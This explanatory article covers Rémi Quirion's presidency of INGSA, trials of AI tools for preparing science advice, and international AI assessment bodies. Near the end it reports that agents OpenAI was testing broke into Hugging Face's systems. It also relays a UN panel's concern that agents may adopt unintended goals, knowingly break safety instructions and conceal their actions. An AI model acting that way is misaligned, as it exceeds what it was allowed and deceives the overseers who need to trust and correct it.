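# Rémi Quirion's presidency of INGSA and international science advice on AI

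## What INGSA is and what its president does

Rémi Quirion is a Canadian neuroscientist who served as Quebec's first chief scientist from 2011 to 2026. Since 1 September 2021 he has also been president of the International Network for Governmental Science Advice (INGSA), a worldwide membership network for people who work between research and public policy. Both jobs concern science advice, which means telling governments what research shows in a form they can use, and leaving the decisions to them. During his presidency, artificial intelligence has come up at the network's meetings both as a tool for preparing advice and as a subject on which governments need advice. The weight of a statement on AI depends on who made it and in what capacity, so this section explains the network's rules first.

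### How science advice works

Science advice usually starts with a question from someone in government. The adviser finds out what research has established, and how firmly, then explains this and what is still unknown in terms an official can use. The official makes the decision and has to weigh social and economic effects as well as the science.

Quirion gave a good example of science advice in *I shaped this role as I went along*, a University Affairs interview from the end of his time as chief scientist. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Quebec's premier asked him what was known about the virus. "Nothing," Quirion replied. The premier objected that he could not say that at a press conference because people would panic. There was almost no evidence, and Quirion's advice reported that accurately. The premier still had to decide what to tell the public.

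When Quirion became Quebec's chief scientist in 2011, the job had no description, so he phoned counterparts in England, Australia and New Zealand and asked what they did when a politician called. He learned to answer quickly, suggest ways forward and not get invested in the result, as an advocate would. Paul Dufour, a science-policy specialist at the University of Ottawa who has helped Quirion with his INGSA work, takes a similar view. Dufour (2025) wrote in *Celebrating Quebec's –and the globe's– chief scientist* that effective science advice "is never really about policy-making".

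In practice the line is less clear. People in the field distinguish "science for policy", such as advice on a virus, from "policy for science", which covers how a government funds and organises research. Allen, Mills and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Transformation Imperative*, the volume of essays INGSA published for its Kigali conference, that practitioners now see the two as dependent on each other. Quirion did both, because Quebec's chief scientist also runs the province's public research funder, the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ). On research policy he was openly an advocate. He told University Affairs that Quebec, which spends 2.2% of its GDP on research, does not yet support science adequately, and in the FRQ's 2024–2025 annual report he called himself "a staunch defender of science and academic freedom". Advocacy is reasonable for the head of a research funder, but it is a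 different job from advising a premier on scientific evidence.

### The network and its money

INGSA grew out of a 2014 conference in Auckland. Peter Gluckman, then New Zealand's chief science adviser, convened the conference with the International Council for Science. INGSA describes it as the first major global summit of senior science advisers. The network is now an affiliated body of the International Science Council (ISC), a global body of scientific organisations. It has charitable status in New Zealand and its secretariat is at the University of Auckland, according to INGSA's *Governance* page.

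In the prospectus for its next conference, INGSA (2026) reports over 6,500 members in more than 160 countries. Joining is free, and under INGSA's *Rules of International Network for Governmental Science Advice Incorporated* (2026), anyone who signs up becomes an associate member and can vote only in board elections. Only full members, who sit on the governing board or on the steering committee of a chapter or division, can vote on the rules. The 6,500 figure therefore includes everyone who has signed up, and presumably many fewer are working science advisers.

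The society's annual returns, on the Charities Register's *International Network for Governmental Science Advice Incorporated* page, show no income or spending for any of the four years to March 2025. INGSA has staff and holds international conferences, so other bodies must handle its funds. The ISC acted as trustee of those funds in 2021. The society's rules also provide for a separate INGSA Trust, which can hold money the society does not immediately need until the board recalls it.

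INGSA's funders are publicly known. Allen and colleagues, who are INGSA staff, thank Canada's International Development Research Centre, the Wellcome Trust, the Royal Society, the National Science Foundation and the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), among others. The FRQ also housed the network's Office of the President. Its *Divulgation des renseignements relatifs aux dépenses* (2026), a disclosure of travel costs, lists a strategic adviser for "INGSA and international affairs" and a vice-president's trip to an INGSA conference in England. Quirion's presidency thus relied heavily on the provincial agency he ran.

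INGSA has five regional chapters. The African chapter opened in 2016 and the Asian one in Malaysia in 2017. A chapter for Latin America and the Caribbean was running by 2021, while those for Europe and North America were still in development at the time of the Kigali conference. The European chapter opened in March 2025 with a conference at Queen's College, Oxford. To prepare for it, INGSA ran a project on how language and culture affect advice. One early finding was that words such as "risk" and "uncertainty" are hard to translate accurately, and that the differences can change how people judge the advice.

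Besides its chapters, INGSA has communities of practice, which its rules call interest divisions, for people who do the same kind of work. One is the Foreign Ministries Science and Technology Advice Network, founded in 2016 for specialists inside ministries of foreign affairs. INGSA also trains advisers. Its African chapter started the third cohort of a skills programme on 1 October 2024, according to INGSA, and has been setting up a training and networking hub with the University of Rwanda.

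The conferences are INGSA's most visible work. After Auckland, INGSA met in Brussels in 2016 and Tokyo in 2018. Quirion hosted the fourth conference in Montreal and online from 30 August to 2 September 2021. The FRQ promised over 2,000 delegates from more than 130 countries in an announcement republished as Science|Business' *Québec chief scientist to host international conference on science advice* (2021). Most of them probably attended remotely, since INGSA staff wrote in the slides of INGSA's *The Transformation Imperative* that Kigali was the first in-person conference since Tokyo.

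The Kigali conference, held from 1 to 3 May 2024, was much smaller and was INGSA's first in the Global South. INGSA reports that 300 people from 65 countries attended, with 120 speakers in 22 sessions, some of which were on AI. The sixth conference will take place in Kuching, Malaysia, from 1 to 4 November 2027. INGSA charges no registration fee and looks for sponsors to cover the cost.

### From Gluckman to Quirion

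Quirion's background is in brain research, not computing. He earned a doctorate in pharmacology at the Université de Sherbrooke in 1980, became a professor of psychiatry at McGill University and directed the research centre of the Douglas mental health institute. He was also the first scientific director of Canada's national institute for neuroscience, mental health and addiction research. His best-known work is on the chemistry of Alzheimer's disease, depression and pain.

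Quirion took over from Gluckman on 1 September 2021, during the Montreal conference. The sources disagree about whether Gluckman had been president before him. The FRQ wrote in its announcement that Quirion would replace Gluckman "as President of INGSA" and would be the first Canadian to hold the position. INGSA's *Prof Rémi Quirion* profile describes him as the network's first president.

INGSA's version is almost certainly the correct one. Gluckman's title was chair. He appears as chair from 2014 to 2021 in the Centre for the Study of Social Cohesion's *Professor Sir Peter Gluckman*, an Oxford profile, and an older page, INGSA's *Prof Sir Peter Gluckman*, also has him chairing the organisation. His deputy, James Wilsdon, is on the charities register as a former vice-chair. Then came INGSA's *Rules of International Network for Government Science Advice Incorporated* (2021), which provided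 for the first elected board, with a president and three vice-presidents. Quirion is therefore the second person to lead INGSA and the first to do so as president. (The register puts the date 1 July 2017 beside his name. That cannot be the start of his presidency, and may be when he joined an earlier board.)

INGSA's 2021 rules limited a president to one three-year term, so Quirion should have left in 2024. The March 2026 rules keep the three-year term but let officers stand again without limit. It is unclear when INGSA dropped the old restriction, or whether the members voted on a second term for him.

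Quirion stayed on as president and very probably still held the office in December 2026. Dufour wrote in November 2025 that he "still chairs" the network, and the charities register entry, which INGSA last updated in March 2026, still lists him as president. The latest evidence is INGSA's *FMSTAN 10th Anniversary Symposium* (2026) page, last changed in mid-September, for a meeting at UNESCO in Paris on 9 November 2026. It lists him as a speaker with the title "Chair of INGSA & Inaugural Chief Scientist of Québec". The president chairs the board, so "chair" very likely refers to the same office.

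Quirion is no longer Quebec's chief scientist. His former office, the Scientifique en chef du Québec, marked the end of his nearly fifteen years there with a retrospective, *Bilan du scientifique en chef 2011-2026* (2026). Jérôme Dupras now holds the post, and in October 2026 he was touring the province's universities and colleges, according to ULaval nouvelles' *Le scientifique en chef du Québec en visite à l'Université Laval* (2026). It is unclear what the change means for an INGSA presidency that the FRQ had housed and staffed.

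### What the president can and cannot do

The president's formal powers are modest. He chairs the governing board and the general meetings, where he has one vote like everyone else and a casting vote. He is the board's legal representative and recommends who should co-chair its committees. An executive director runs the secretariat and answers to the board, through the president, for the network's general performance. The whole board is responsible for fundraising, although a president who spends much of the year among ministers and research funders is well placed to help.

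INGSA needs its board's approval to publish an in-depth report with policy implications or to work substantively with an international agency. INGSA's executive director and the ISC's chief executive must then agree on how to carry out the work, and if they cannot, the matter goes to the ISC's board. A major INGSA report on AI policy would presumably have to follow this procedure, so the president could not issue one alone.

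He also has no authority over governments. INGSA exists to connect people and help them use evidence, and no state is a party to its rules. Nor can he speak for every member. Associate members, who make up nearly all of the 6,500, vote only on who sits on the board, so a position the president or the board takes does not have their consent.

The president's remaining work is to represent the network, bring people together and sign partnerships, and Quirion did a lot of all three. The Fonds de recherche du Québec lists his trips as INGSA president for 2024–2025. In September 2024 he joined a meeting of chief scientists at UNESCO in Paris, then lectured on global health at a United Nations science summit in New York. He spoke on research partnerships in Budapest that November and on the roles of science advice in Boston the following February. In March 2025 he took part in a UNESCO ministerial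 dialogue in Paris on how to keep research both open and secure, and went to Oxford for the launch of the European chapter. In June he attended a summit of the Global Young Academy in India. AI is not the stated subject of any of these trips.

The most concrete result was a partnership agreement for a Science & Diplomacy Joint Programme, which INGSA and the FRQ signed in New York with the United Nations University and the UN Secretary-General's office. Quirion headed both INGSA and the FRQ. In its account of the signing, the FRQ promised that Quebec would be "at the forefront" of the programme but gave no terms or funding amounts, so it is hard to tell what INGSA agreed to do.

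His two roles are hard to tell apart elsewhere in the same report. In the English edition, he represented "INGSA and Québec" in Budapest, but in the French original, the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ) mentions only INGSA. In India, he represented Quebec's research community on a trip that the FRQ counted as an INGSA mission. This overlap probably did no harm, but it means that Quirion was not necessarily speaking for INGSA when he gave a speech between 2021 and 2026, even on an INGSA trip.

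The same caution applies to what other people said at INGSA's conferences. INGSA invited the speakers in Kigali and published their essays with an introduction by Quirion, but Allen and colleagues tell readers to take each essay as "the opening provocation" of a session speaker. An essay on AI in that collection is therefore its author's view, not INGSA policy.

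## Using AI to prepare scientific advice for governments

Preparing scientific advice starts with finding and reading research, which Chris Tyler used to do in the UK House of Commons. He is now at University College London, and in 2024 he led INGSA's group on advice to legislatures. In the Copyright Clearance Center podcast *Government Policy, Science Research, and Machine Authors* (2024), he recalled how long he used to spend scoping new inquiries for parliamentary committees, and said he would have loved to put the questions to ChatGPT. He expected AI to take over much of the "donkey work" and leave advisers more time to talk to politicians and write briefs for them individually.

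### From a Nature commentary to Kigali

Tyler had already made this case in the journal Nature. In *AI tools as science policy advisers*, Tyler, Akerlof and colleagues (2023) asked how governments might make constructive use of large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can answer questions, summarise and draft. According to a summary, also titled *AI tools as science policy advisers*, from CSET, the research centre of two of the authors, the main tasks they saw for AI were drafting policy briefs and synthesising evidence, which means finding, judging and combining the studies relevant to a question.

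Tyler and colleagues listed dangers that people were already discussing in 2023, such as lost jobs, over-reliance on AI and AI-generated disinformation that could undermine democracies. They thought the tools could be excellent at synthesis, but only with "appropriate safeguards and humans in the loop".

In *Game Changing Tools for Evidence Synthesis*, a report from about the same time, Mulgan and O'Meara called ChatGPT wonderful for a rough first draft, but said that its information was often out of date, that it could not tell good evidence from bad, and that it sometimes made things up. They still expected such tools to transform policymakers' daily work, especially if people and machines worked together.

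INGSA took up the idea at its Kigali conference on 1 May 2024, in a session called "AI for Evidence-Informed Policymaking: Developing a Framework". Two of the four panellists, Tyler and David Budtz Pedersen of Aalborg University, had co-written the Nature commentary. The others were Rhona Mijumbi, who co-directs a centre for rapid evidence synthesis in Uganda, and Ronald Munatsi, who directs the Zimbabwe Evidence Informed Policy Network. INGSA had scheduled Quirion to speak in another session at the same time, on how to define excellence in research.

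According to the session plan, universities and technology companies would probably supply the technical knowledge, while only governments could meet the demand for "robust governance, transparency, and accountability". The organisers also required that science advice remain scientifically credible, politically legitimate and relevant to policymakers' needs when AI helps to prepare it. Advice can meet one of these criteria but not another. For example, a tool that searches only the leading English-language journals might produce a credible summary that a government in francophone Africa could reasonably reject because it left out the region's own research.

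Munatsi's essay for the session was much more confident than the plan. He wrote that AI now makes it possible to forecast the results of decisions, and that this is "even more desirable" where a decision could harm the people it affects. He cited no trial or working policy tool, and high stakes seem to me a reason for more checking first. Allen and colleagues, who edited the conference essays, expected AI to revolutionise their practice but asked, "with what safeguards?" In his introduction to the volume, Quirion referred to "our inevitable plunge into AI-assisted evidence development" and called for a balance of enthusiasm and scepticism, but did not say where that balance lay.

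INGSA does not seem to have finished the framework. Its *News & Events* page, which covers late 2024 to 2026, lists workshops, awards and training schemes, but no AI framework. INGSA's account of the European chapter's first conference in 2025 mentions the rise of AI only in passing and does not include a framework among the next steps. The prospectus for the 2027 conference refers once to an "AI-enabled world".

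There is also no sign that INGSA ever had a standing group on AI or digital transformation. The communities of practice on INGSA's *Our People* page include one for legislatures and one for French-speaking countries, but none for AI. Quirion's slides *Leveraging ISC membership* (2025) show the network's chapters and divisions, with no AI group among them. An informal or short-lived group might not appear in either source.

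### One policy question, step by step

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial that shows what the proposal involves in practice. Between January and March 2024, two junior researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a policy research organisation, separately answered a question from two UK ministries about how the spread of new technology affects UK growth and productivity. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two AI tools for finding papers, Elicit and Consensus.

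| Step | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | 23 | 16 |
| Screening | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing the chosen studies | 34 | 15 |
| Combining them and writing up | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The work starts with narrowing the question, which was too broad to search for. The team and the ministries limited it to empirical studies of businesses, published since 2000, in the UK or similar economies. They also wanted to know how technology raises productivity, not only by how much. AI can help by suggesting narrower questions. The OECD's *AI in policy evaluation* describes how ChatGPT's Deep Research splits a complex question into parts and answers them in sequence. These parts may be sensible but not address the decision the ministry has to make, so an adviser has to check them with the officials who asked. The adviser should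 also check what the limits exclude. For example, the team counted France and Germany as similar economies but excluded everything not written in English.

The researcher without AI searched Google and Google Scholar, followed up references and collected 77 candidate studies. The researcher with AI used Elicit and Consensus and collected 35. When the team ran the same query in Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results had no papers in common. The two final reviews drew on 38 different studies in total, only four of which were in both. The researchers' own judgement explains some of this difference, but one AI search still does not reliably show what research exists. A person needs to run a second search by another route and open each paper to confirm that it is real and contains what the tool reports.

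Screening means deciding which papers meet the agreed criteria. The second researcher gave Claude the papers and the criteria, then checked its choices by hand. This took four hours longer than screening without AI. According to Egan and colleagues, the other researcher had already got to know the papers while searching, so some of the time AI saved in the search was lost during screening. Wrong exclusions are the most worrying errors, because nobody working on the later stages will see the missing study. Someone should therefore read a sample of the rejected papers as well as the accepted ones.

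The next step, assessing the quality of each study, has proved hard to automate. Egan and colleagues did not time it separately. The British foundation Nesta builds an AI tool for policymakers called Policy Atlas, and at first had a language model give each document up to five stars. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that the ratings were inconsistent and that users could not tell where they came from. Nesta now has the model sort documents by type, such as systematic review or expert opinion, and fixed rules turn the type into a score. In a test on 90 documents that people had already labelled, the best model, GPT-5.2, classified 76.7% correctly and got about 21 wrong.

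A correct label does not determine how much weight a study deserves. The model labels studies from the title and abstract alone, so a careless systematic review would start with the same high score as a careful one. A strong study may also have little relevance to the question. The AI-assisted review of technology and growth included a 2007 comparison of factories that had adopted information technology. The study may be excellent, but an adviser would have to judge how far its findings apply to quantum computing, one of the technologies the ministry had in mind.

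AI saved the most time on analysing and combining the studies. Each review identified six ways in which technology affects growth, and Egan and colleagues matched four of them by theme. I think the match is looser than it sounds. Under "cost barriers", the review without AI found that larger firms cope better with the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review found that new technology can lower costs, particularly for small firms. Both can be true, but a minister deciding whether to subsidise small firms would draw rather different conclusions from them. An adviser has to trace each finding back to its studies and check whether those studies disagree.

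The last step is writing the draft. The ministries thought the first version written without AI was stronger. The AI-assisted version was somewhat stilted and needed almost nine more hours of revision. One of its final conclusions was that manufacturers should embrace robots, which is advice for companies, although the readers were civil servants. Rachel Martin of the publisher Elsevier, who helped to test machine-written briefs on advisers and their clients, told the Copyright Clearance Center podcast that readers found them well written but wanted a clear number they could cite. So a person must check every figure against its source and make sure the brief includes the uncertainties reported in the studies.

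Overall, AI cut the working time by 23%, and Egan and colleagues judged the finished reviews to be similar in quality. The comparison covered one question and two people, so the saving may partly reflect who those people were. Egan and colleagues describe it as a case study and do not generalise from it.

### A larger trial

Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, tested AI on a wider range of real requests. They work on a programme that answers research questions for the UK's foreign ministry, often within a month or two. Ten researchers used AI on nineteen of the programme's outputs from October 2024 to April 2025. Fifteen were rapid reviews that each took six days of desk research, and the rest ranged from a one-day summary to twenty-day reports.

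They tried three kinds of tool: a general chat tool that ran on models "such as GPT-4", a research assistant that searches academic papers and extracts data from them, and software that manages systematic reviews and uses text-mining to pick out relevant studies. They did not name the products. The researchers filled in a form for each output, answered three polls and discussed the tools in workshops.

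They were lukewarm about the tools, rating them "ideal" for four of the nineteen outputs, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for eleven and "no use" for three. The tools helped most at the start, when a researcher was getting to know a topic or clarifying the question, and less with judging sources and writing. Speed got the best reviews, with 44% of comments positive and 6% negative, compared with 22% and 28% for quality. The systematic review software had only one real trial, on a regular summary of new mpox research, which failed because the team could not fit the software into the existing routine.

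These are the researchers' opinions. Unlike the Behavioural Insights Team, they did not write a second version of each report without AI, so the pilot cannot show how many hours the tools saved or how many mistakes they caused. Researchers also could not upload documents, for legal and confidentiality reasons, and were not supposed to generate text for the reviews. In the earlier trial, giving papers to Claude to summarise had saved the most time. Avis and colleagues largely left out this use, which may explain part of their less favourable result.

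The models in both trials are long out of date, and at least one of the old failures is now much less common. Avis and colleagues recount that in 2023 Michael Haman and Milan Školník asked ChatGPT to find papers for a literature review. Two-thirds of the papers it gave them did not exist, and they advised researchers not to use it. They repeated the test two years later with Deep Research, found it very effective at identifying real and influential papers, and reversed their advice.

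Evidence on complete reviews for policymakers has developed more slowly. NIHR Policy Research Unit in Healthy Ageing's *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025) describes a British project on Elicit, which earlier studies had found useful for exploring a topic and as a second reviewer. It was still unclear whether Elicit could fully replace a review led by people. Innovation Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), written for the UK's main public research funder, called the evidence on AI in policy evaluation "sparse". I expect a current model to beat the 2024 results at finding and summarising papers, perhaps by a lot. Even with a better model, someone would still need to establish what the minister is really deciding and who is accountable for mistakes.

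### Where advisers are few

The case for faster evidence reviews is strong even in rich countries. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, reviews were often out of date by the time they were published, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, a leading producer of medical reviews, told the magazine that the current way of producing them is "not sustainable".

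The case for using AI is stronger still where hardly anyone is available to do the work. Another Kigali session, "Push and Pull: Science Advice for Legislatures", was about parliaments in developing countries, which often lack both qualified advisers and the money to hire them. INGSA put "new AI and information tools" on the agenda alongside staffing and procedures. Tyler and Munatsi spoke again, along with Henriette Canino, another co-author of the Nature commentary, Soledad Quiroz Valenzuela of INGSA and the Irish politician Denis Naughten. In his essay for the session, Naughten reported early findings that length and clarity are key to whether members of parliament use a piece of research. Language models can produce short, clear summaries cheaply. Naughten also described a solution that needs no AI, in which a country with too few scientists at home set up a network of those living abroad.

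A parliament with no advisers may get no summary at all without AI, so a fairly reliable AI summary could be worth having even if it would not satisfy a well-staffed ministry. But every step above relies on a person to catch mistakes, and these parliaments have the fewest people to do it. The mistakes may also be worse there. In the foreign ministry pilot, the research assistant favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North, so a legislator in Malawi could get a polished answer based mostly on other countries. To address this in Kenya, IFPRI, a food policy research institute, has suggested connecting AI tools to the collections of local and national research institutions. That seems sensible, but it requires the kind of technical staff that poorer governments struggle to hire.

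Small offices could at least share the job of testing tools. In one such effort outside INGSA, the Evidence Synthesis Infrastructure Collaborative planned to launch a regularly updated inventory of AI tools for evidence synthesis in 2026, according to the McMaster Health Forum's page *Forum working to build and share capacity in AI for policy*. The inventory could spare a parliament's only researcher from working out which tools to trust, though it would not check individual briefs.

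The Kigali plan left accountability to governments, but contracts for AI tools can shift it to users. Avis and colleagues found that several suppliers require users to promise that they own the copyright in anything they upload, and to pay the supplier's legal costs if someone sues. Those costs usually have no cap, and US law would often apply. A licence for the AI research assistant in their pilot cost about £450 a year per person, which many parliaments could probably afford, but a lawsuit over an uploaded journal article could cost far more.

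## AI as a subject on which governments need advice

Governments also need advice about AI itself. They have to decide what to allow, what to buy, which research to fund and how to prepare for accidents. INGSA's conferences have focused less on those decisions than on AI as a tool for advisers.

### AI on the programme

The Kigali conference had fifteen parallel sessions, and INGSA mentioned AI in its descriptions of three. Two of these, on preparing advice and on parliaments, presented AI as a tool for advisers. Only the third, on African leadership in new technology, presented AI as something governments must respond to, and it also covered quantum computing and astronomy. None of the plenary descriptions mentions AI.

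Another session dealt with "disruptive technology" in general, and two satellite events on the last day came close to the subject.

| Kigali event | Technologies named | Why they were on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| AI for evidence-informed policymaking | AI | To help prepare advice |
| Science advice for legislatures | AI | To help parliaments with few advisers |
| Anticipatory science diplomacy | None in particular | To agree on rules before a technology is in use |
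| Disruptive technologies and Africa | AI, quantum computing, astronomy | Companies are moving faster than states |
| Future of science diplomacy (satellite) | AI, quantum computing, mRNA vaccines | Research now matters more in geopolitics |
| Quantum simulation (satellite) | Quantum computing | To practise handling an international crisis |

These descriptions are only plans, and the speakers may have gone well beyond them.

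The 2027 conference in Kuching has no sessions to count yet. In a notice of 23 November 2026, INGSA warned that "technological and social factors" are eroding the common ground people need to reach consensus, with serious effects on trust in democratic institutions. INGSA did not say which technologies it meant, though AI-generated misinformation would fit that description.

INGSA mentioned AI once in the draft agenda for the foreign ministries network's November 2026 symposium at UNESCO, where Quirion and Gluckman were both due to speak. The mention was for a session on the pressures facing multilateralism, in which the organisers wanted to discuss how growing competition, "e.g. in AI", affects cooperation between countries. Rivalry is only one of the problems AI creates for governments, though diplomats would naturally start with it.

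### Two sessions on disruptive technology

The two Kigali sessions on disruptive technology ran at the same time, on the afternoon of 2 May 2024.

One was about anticipating new technologies through diplomacy. Two of its eight speakers came from the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation that tries to identify scientific breakthroughs early enough for diplomats to prepare for them. The others included the director of IBM's research labs in Africa and a science adviser from the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates.

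The organisers argued that international governance is too reactive. They wanted states to consider how a technology will develop, what it will do and how to govern it before it is ready for use. Researchers would tell diplomats which technologies are coming, and the diplomats would work out which countries stand to gain or lose. Negotiations would then begin while few companies or governments had much invested in the outcome. The organisers also asked how underrepresented countries and young people could take part.

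Anticipation is difficult to time. ChatGPT had been public for about eighteen months by then, so it was too late to anticipate chatbots, but there was still time to anticipate AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Diplomats could have asked in 2024 who would be responsible if one company's agent broke into another company's computers, perhaps in a different country. Two years later, agents that OpenAI was testing did break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. States can also act too early and spend years on rules for a technology that never arrives. That would be a serious mistake for a small foreign ministry with two or three science specialists.

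The organisers of the session on African leadership said that well-resourced private companies were developing disruptive technologies at an unprecedented pace, while states were still working out how to approach them from a local perspective. They also complained of "limited international inclusion and solidarity". Yet they saw huge opportunities for African states to "stay ahead" by supporting their own experts and research centres and writing policies suited to their circumstances.

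"Stay ahead" is optimistic for countries that the organisers had just described as trying to catch up. Didas Kayihura Muganga, vice-chancellor of the University of Rwanda, wrote more bluntly in the conference volume edited by Allen and colleagues that Africa is often a consumer of innovative products and that excessive reliance on imported technology holds back innovation in developing countries. His complaint applies well to AI, since very few countries can afford to train a leading model.

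A government that cannot build an AI model still has some power as a buyer. It can decide which models its hospitals use, insist on tests in Kinyarwanda or Chichewa, and join its neighbours in bargaining with suppliers. All of this requires officials who understand the technology, which makes the organisers' emphasis on local experts more convincing than their talk of staying ahead.

But the panel lacked anyone from the companies that were supposedly moving faster than the state. Its five speakers came from government bodies in Rwanda and Malawi, an Egyptian planning centre, an international astronomy office and a mathematics institute in Ghana.

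### The risks that were missing

The organisers of these events worried mostly about power. They feared that companies might outpace governments, poorer countries might have little say, rivalry might weaken cooperation, and rules might come too late. These are serious problems, and an adviser in Malawi probably faces them more often than an adviser in Washington.

Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, does not appear in the Kigali programme. Nor does extreme misuse, such as using AI to develop a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Governments had already discussed both risks. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. Rwanda, the host of INGSA's conference, signed it.

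INGSA's meetings are mainly about how to give advice, whatever the subject, so the omission does not show that members dismissed these risks. However, the organisers did imagine a disaster for the quantum simulation, and there was no equivalent exercise for AI. The simulation, which INGSA ran with GESDA and the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, was set in 2032, when a few states had powerful quantum computers and a crisis with "tremendous consequences for the planet" was building. Participants had to negotiate at an imaginary international symposium.

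### What Quirion has said about AI

Quirion's known public statements on AI are brief and mostly concern its use by advisers. In his welcome message for Kigali, he called AI-assisted evidence inevitable and wrote that "the acceleration of algorithmic social media" had made the work of science advisers harder. He added that misinformation was "stress-testing" the way they work, especially during the pandemic. This is his clearest criticism of a digital technology, but it concerns the algorithms that select what people see online, and he did not extend it to AI in general.

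Near the end of Quirion's time as chief scientist, University Affairs asked him in an interview what the job should look like in ten or fifteen years. He replied that "AI tools like ChatGPT should be integrated". He thought they were already useful for getting basic information on an unfamiliar subject, as long as someone checked it. But he considered human contact essential to keeping the trust of elected officials, and said AI could not replace it.

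Advisers are least able to notice ChatGPT's mistakes on subjects they don't know well. A neuroscientist who asks it about battery chemistry may get a good introduction, but will probably need to consult a chemist before advising a minister. Quirion's "quality checks" therefore depend on having a network of specialists to call. Maintaining and using such a network was much of his job in Quebec, and INGSA exists to encourage this kind of contact.

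The interviewer did not ask him about the dangers of AI, and he did not raise them. He spoke at greater length about political attacks on science in the United States, which he had never expected to see in his lifetime. When asked about the main obstacles to spreading information, he talked about training more researchers to communicate with the public.

The Fonds de recherche du Québec (2026) disclosed that Quirion's trip to Bangalore and Geneva between 31 January and 6 February 2026 included a day of discussion about AI's effects on society, organised by OBVIA, an international observatory on the subject. The disclosure gives the purpose of the trip but not what he said at the event.

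None of this shows how worried Quirion is, if at all, about loss of control or extreme misuse.

### The International Science Council's checklist

The International Science Council (ISC) offered more practical help in 2024 with a guide for policymakers on evaluating fast-developing technologies, including AI. The guide is a checklist of possible effects on wellbeing, economics, politics, the environment and security. Officials can use it to find what they have overlooked before they commit themselves.

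Gluckman was the ISC's president at the time. He and Hema Sridhar, a former chief scientist at New Zealand's defence ministry, wrote the 2023 discussion paper from which the guide developed. He had stopped chairing INGSA in 2021. INGSA is affiliated with the ISC, but the ISC issued the guide under its own name, and the guide is not a statement of INGSA's position or Quirion's.

To see how such a checklist works, suppose a foreign company offers a health ministry an AI system for rural clinics. The system would answer patients' questions and tell nurses which patients to refer to hospital, and the first two years would be free.

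On wellbeing, the ministry would need to know whether patients do better with the system than with their current care, which in some villages may not include a doctor. It could run the system in a few clinics and have doctors review the referrals. The test should include patients who speak minority languages, because poor results for them might not show up in an average score.

Under economics, the free period matters less than the price in year three. By then nurses may depend on the system, and the ministry will be in a weak position to negotiate. It should therefore agree on the later price now and include the cost of internet connections and repairs.

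The political questions are about responsibility. If the system misses a case of meningitis, patients need to know whether to complain to the nurse, the ministry or the company. The ministry would also have to decide who may use patients' data and whether it can publish the error rate if the company objects.

The environmental impact is probably small for a few hundred clinics using servers abroad. It would matter more if the company also wanted to build a data centre in a region short of water or electricity.

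Security risks could change the decision. The company might withdraw the service, its home government might cut off access, or hackers might steal patients' records. The ministry should also ask what the system can do without a person's approval, because a program that suggests a referral is much easier to contain than one that can order drugs or change medical records.

After working through these questions, the ministry might accept a one-year pilot in twenty clinics. It could fix the later price in advance, keep a copy of all records in the country and limit the system to giving advice. The checklist would have helped the ministry find those conditions, but the minister would still have to decide how many missed illnesses are acceptable in a district without a doctor. The ministry also couldn't use a checklist to find out whether the underlying model tends to ignore instructions or hide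 mistakes, so it would need evidence from people who study such models directly.

### Bodies that assess AI directly

Two international efforts now collect that evidence. One is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs the large group of experts who write it. They summarise research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The International AI Safety Report does not recommend particular policies, so it is science advice in INGSA's sense.

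The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and first met in person in Madrid in April 2026. At Kigali, Gluckman had taken part in a session on science advice in the multilateral system, where the organisers complained that international bodies used science very unevenly and lacked good channels to scientists. The UN panel at least gives these bodies a channel to scientists on AI.

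The UN panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The panel's members said that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, warned that scientists cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

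In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took up loss of control, which had been missing from the Kigali programme. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long identified for losing control of an AI system had now occurred together in a real one: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

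The panel's simplest explanation was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety. It saw useful practices in aviation and medicine, such as reporting incidents and having outsiders examine them, but doubted they would be enough for more capable agents.

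INGSA does nothing comparable. It has no mandate from governments to assess AI, and its conference speakers do not have to agree on anything. Talks on its platform can also be misleading. INGSA later disclosed that a speaker in a Kigali session on cities had announced a new training centre for Africa and named supporters who had not agreed to support it. INGSA said it had not known about the announcement beforehand and would add a statement to the recording. A voluntary network that hosts so many speakers will sometimes have this problem, which is a good reason not to treat a conference talk as an assessment.

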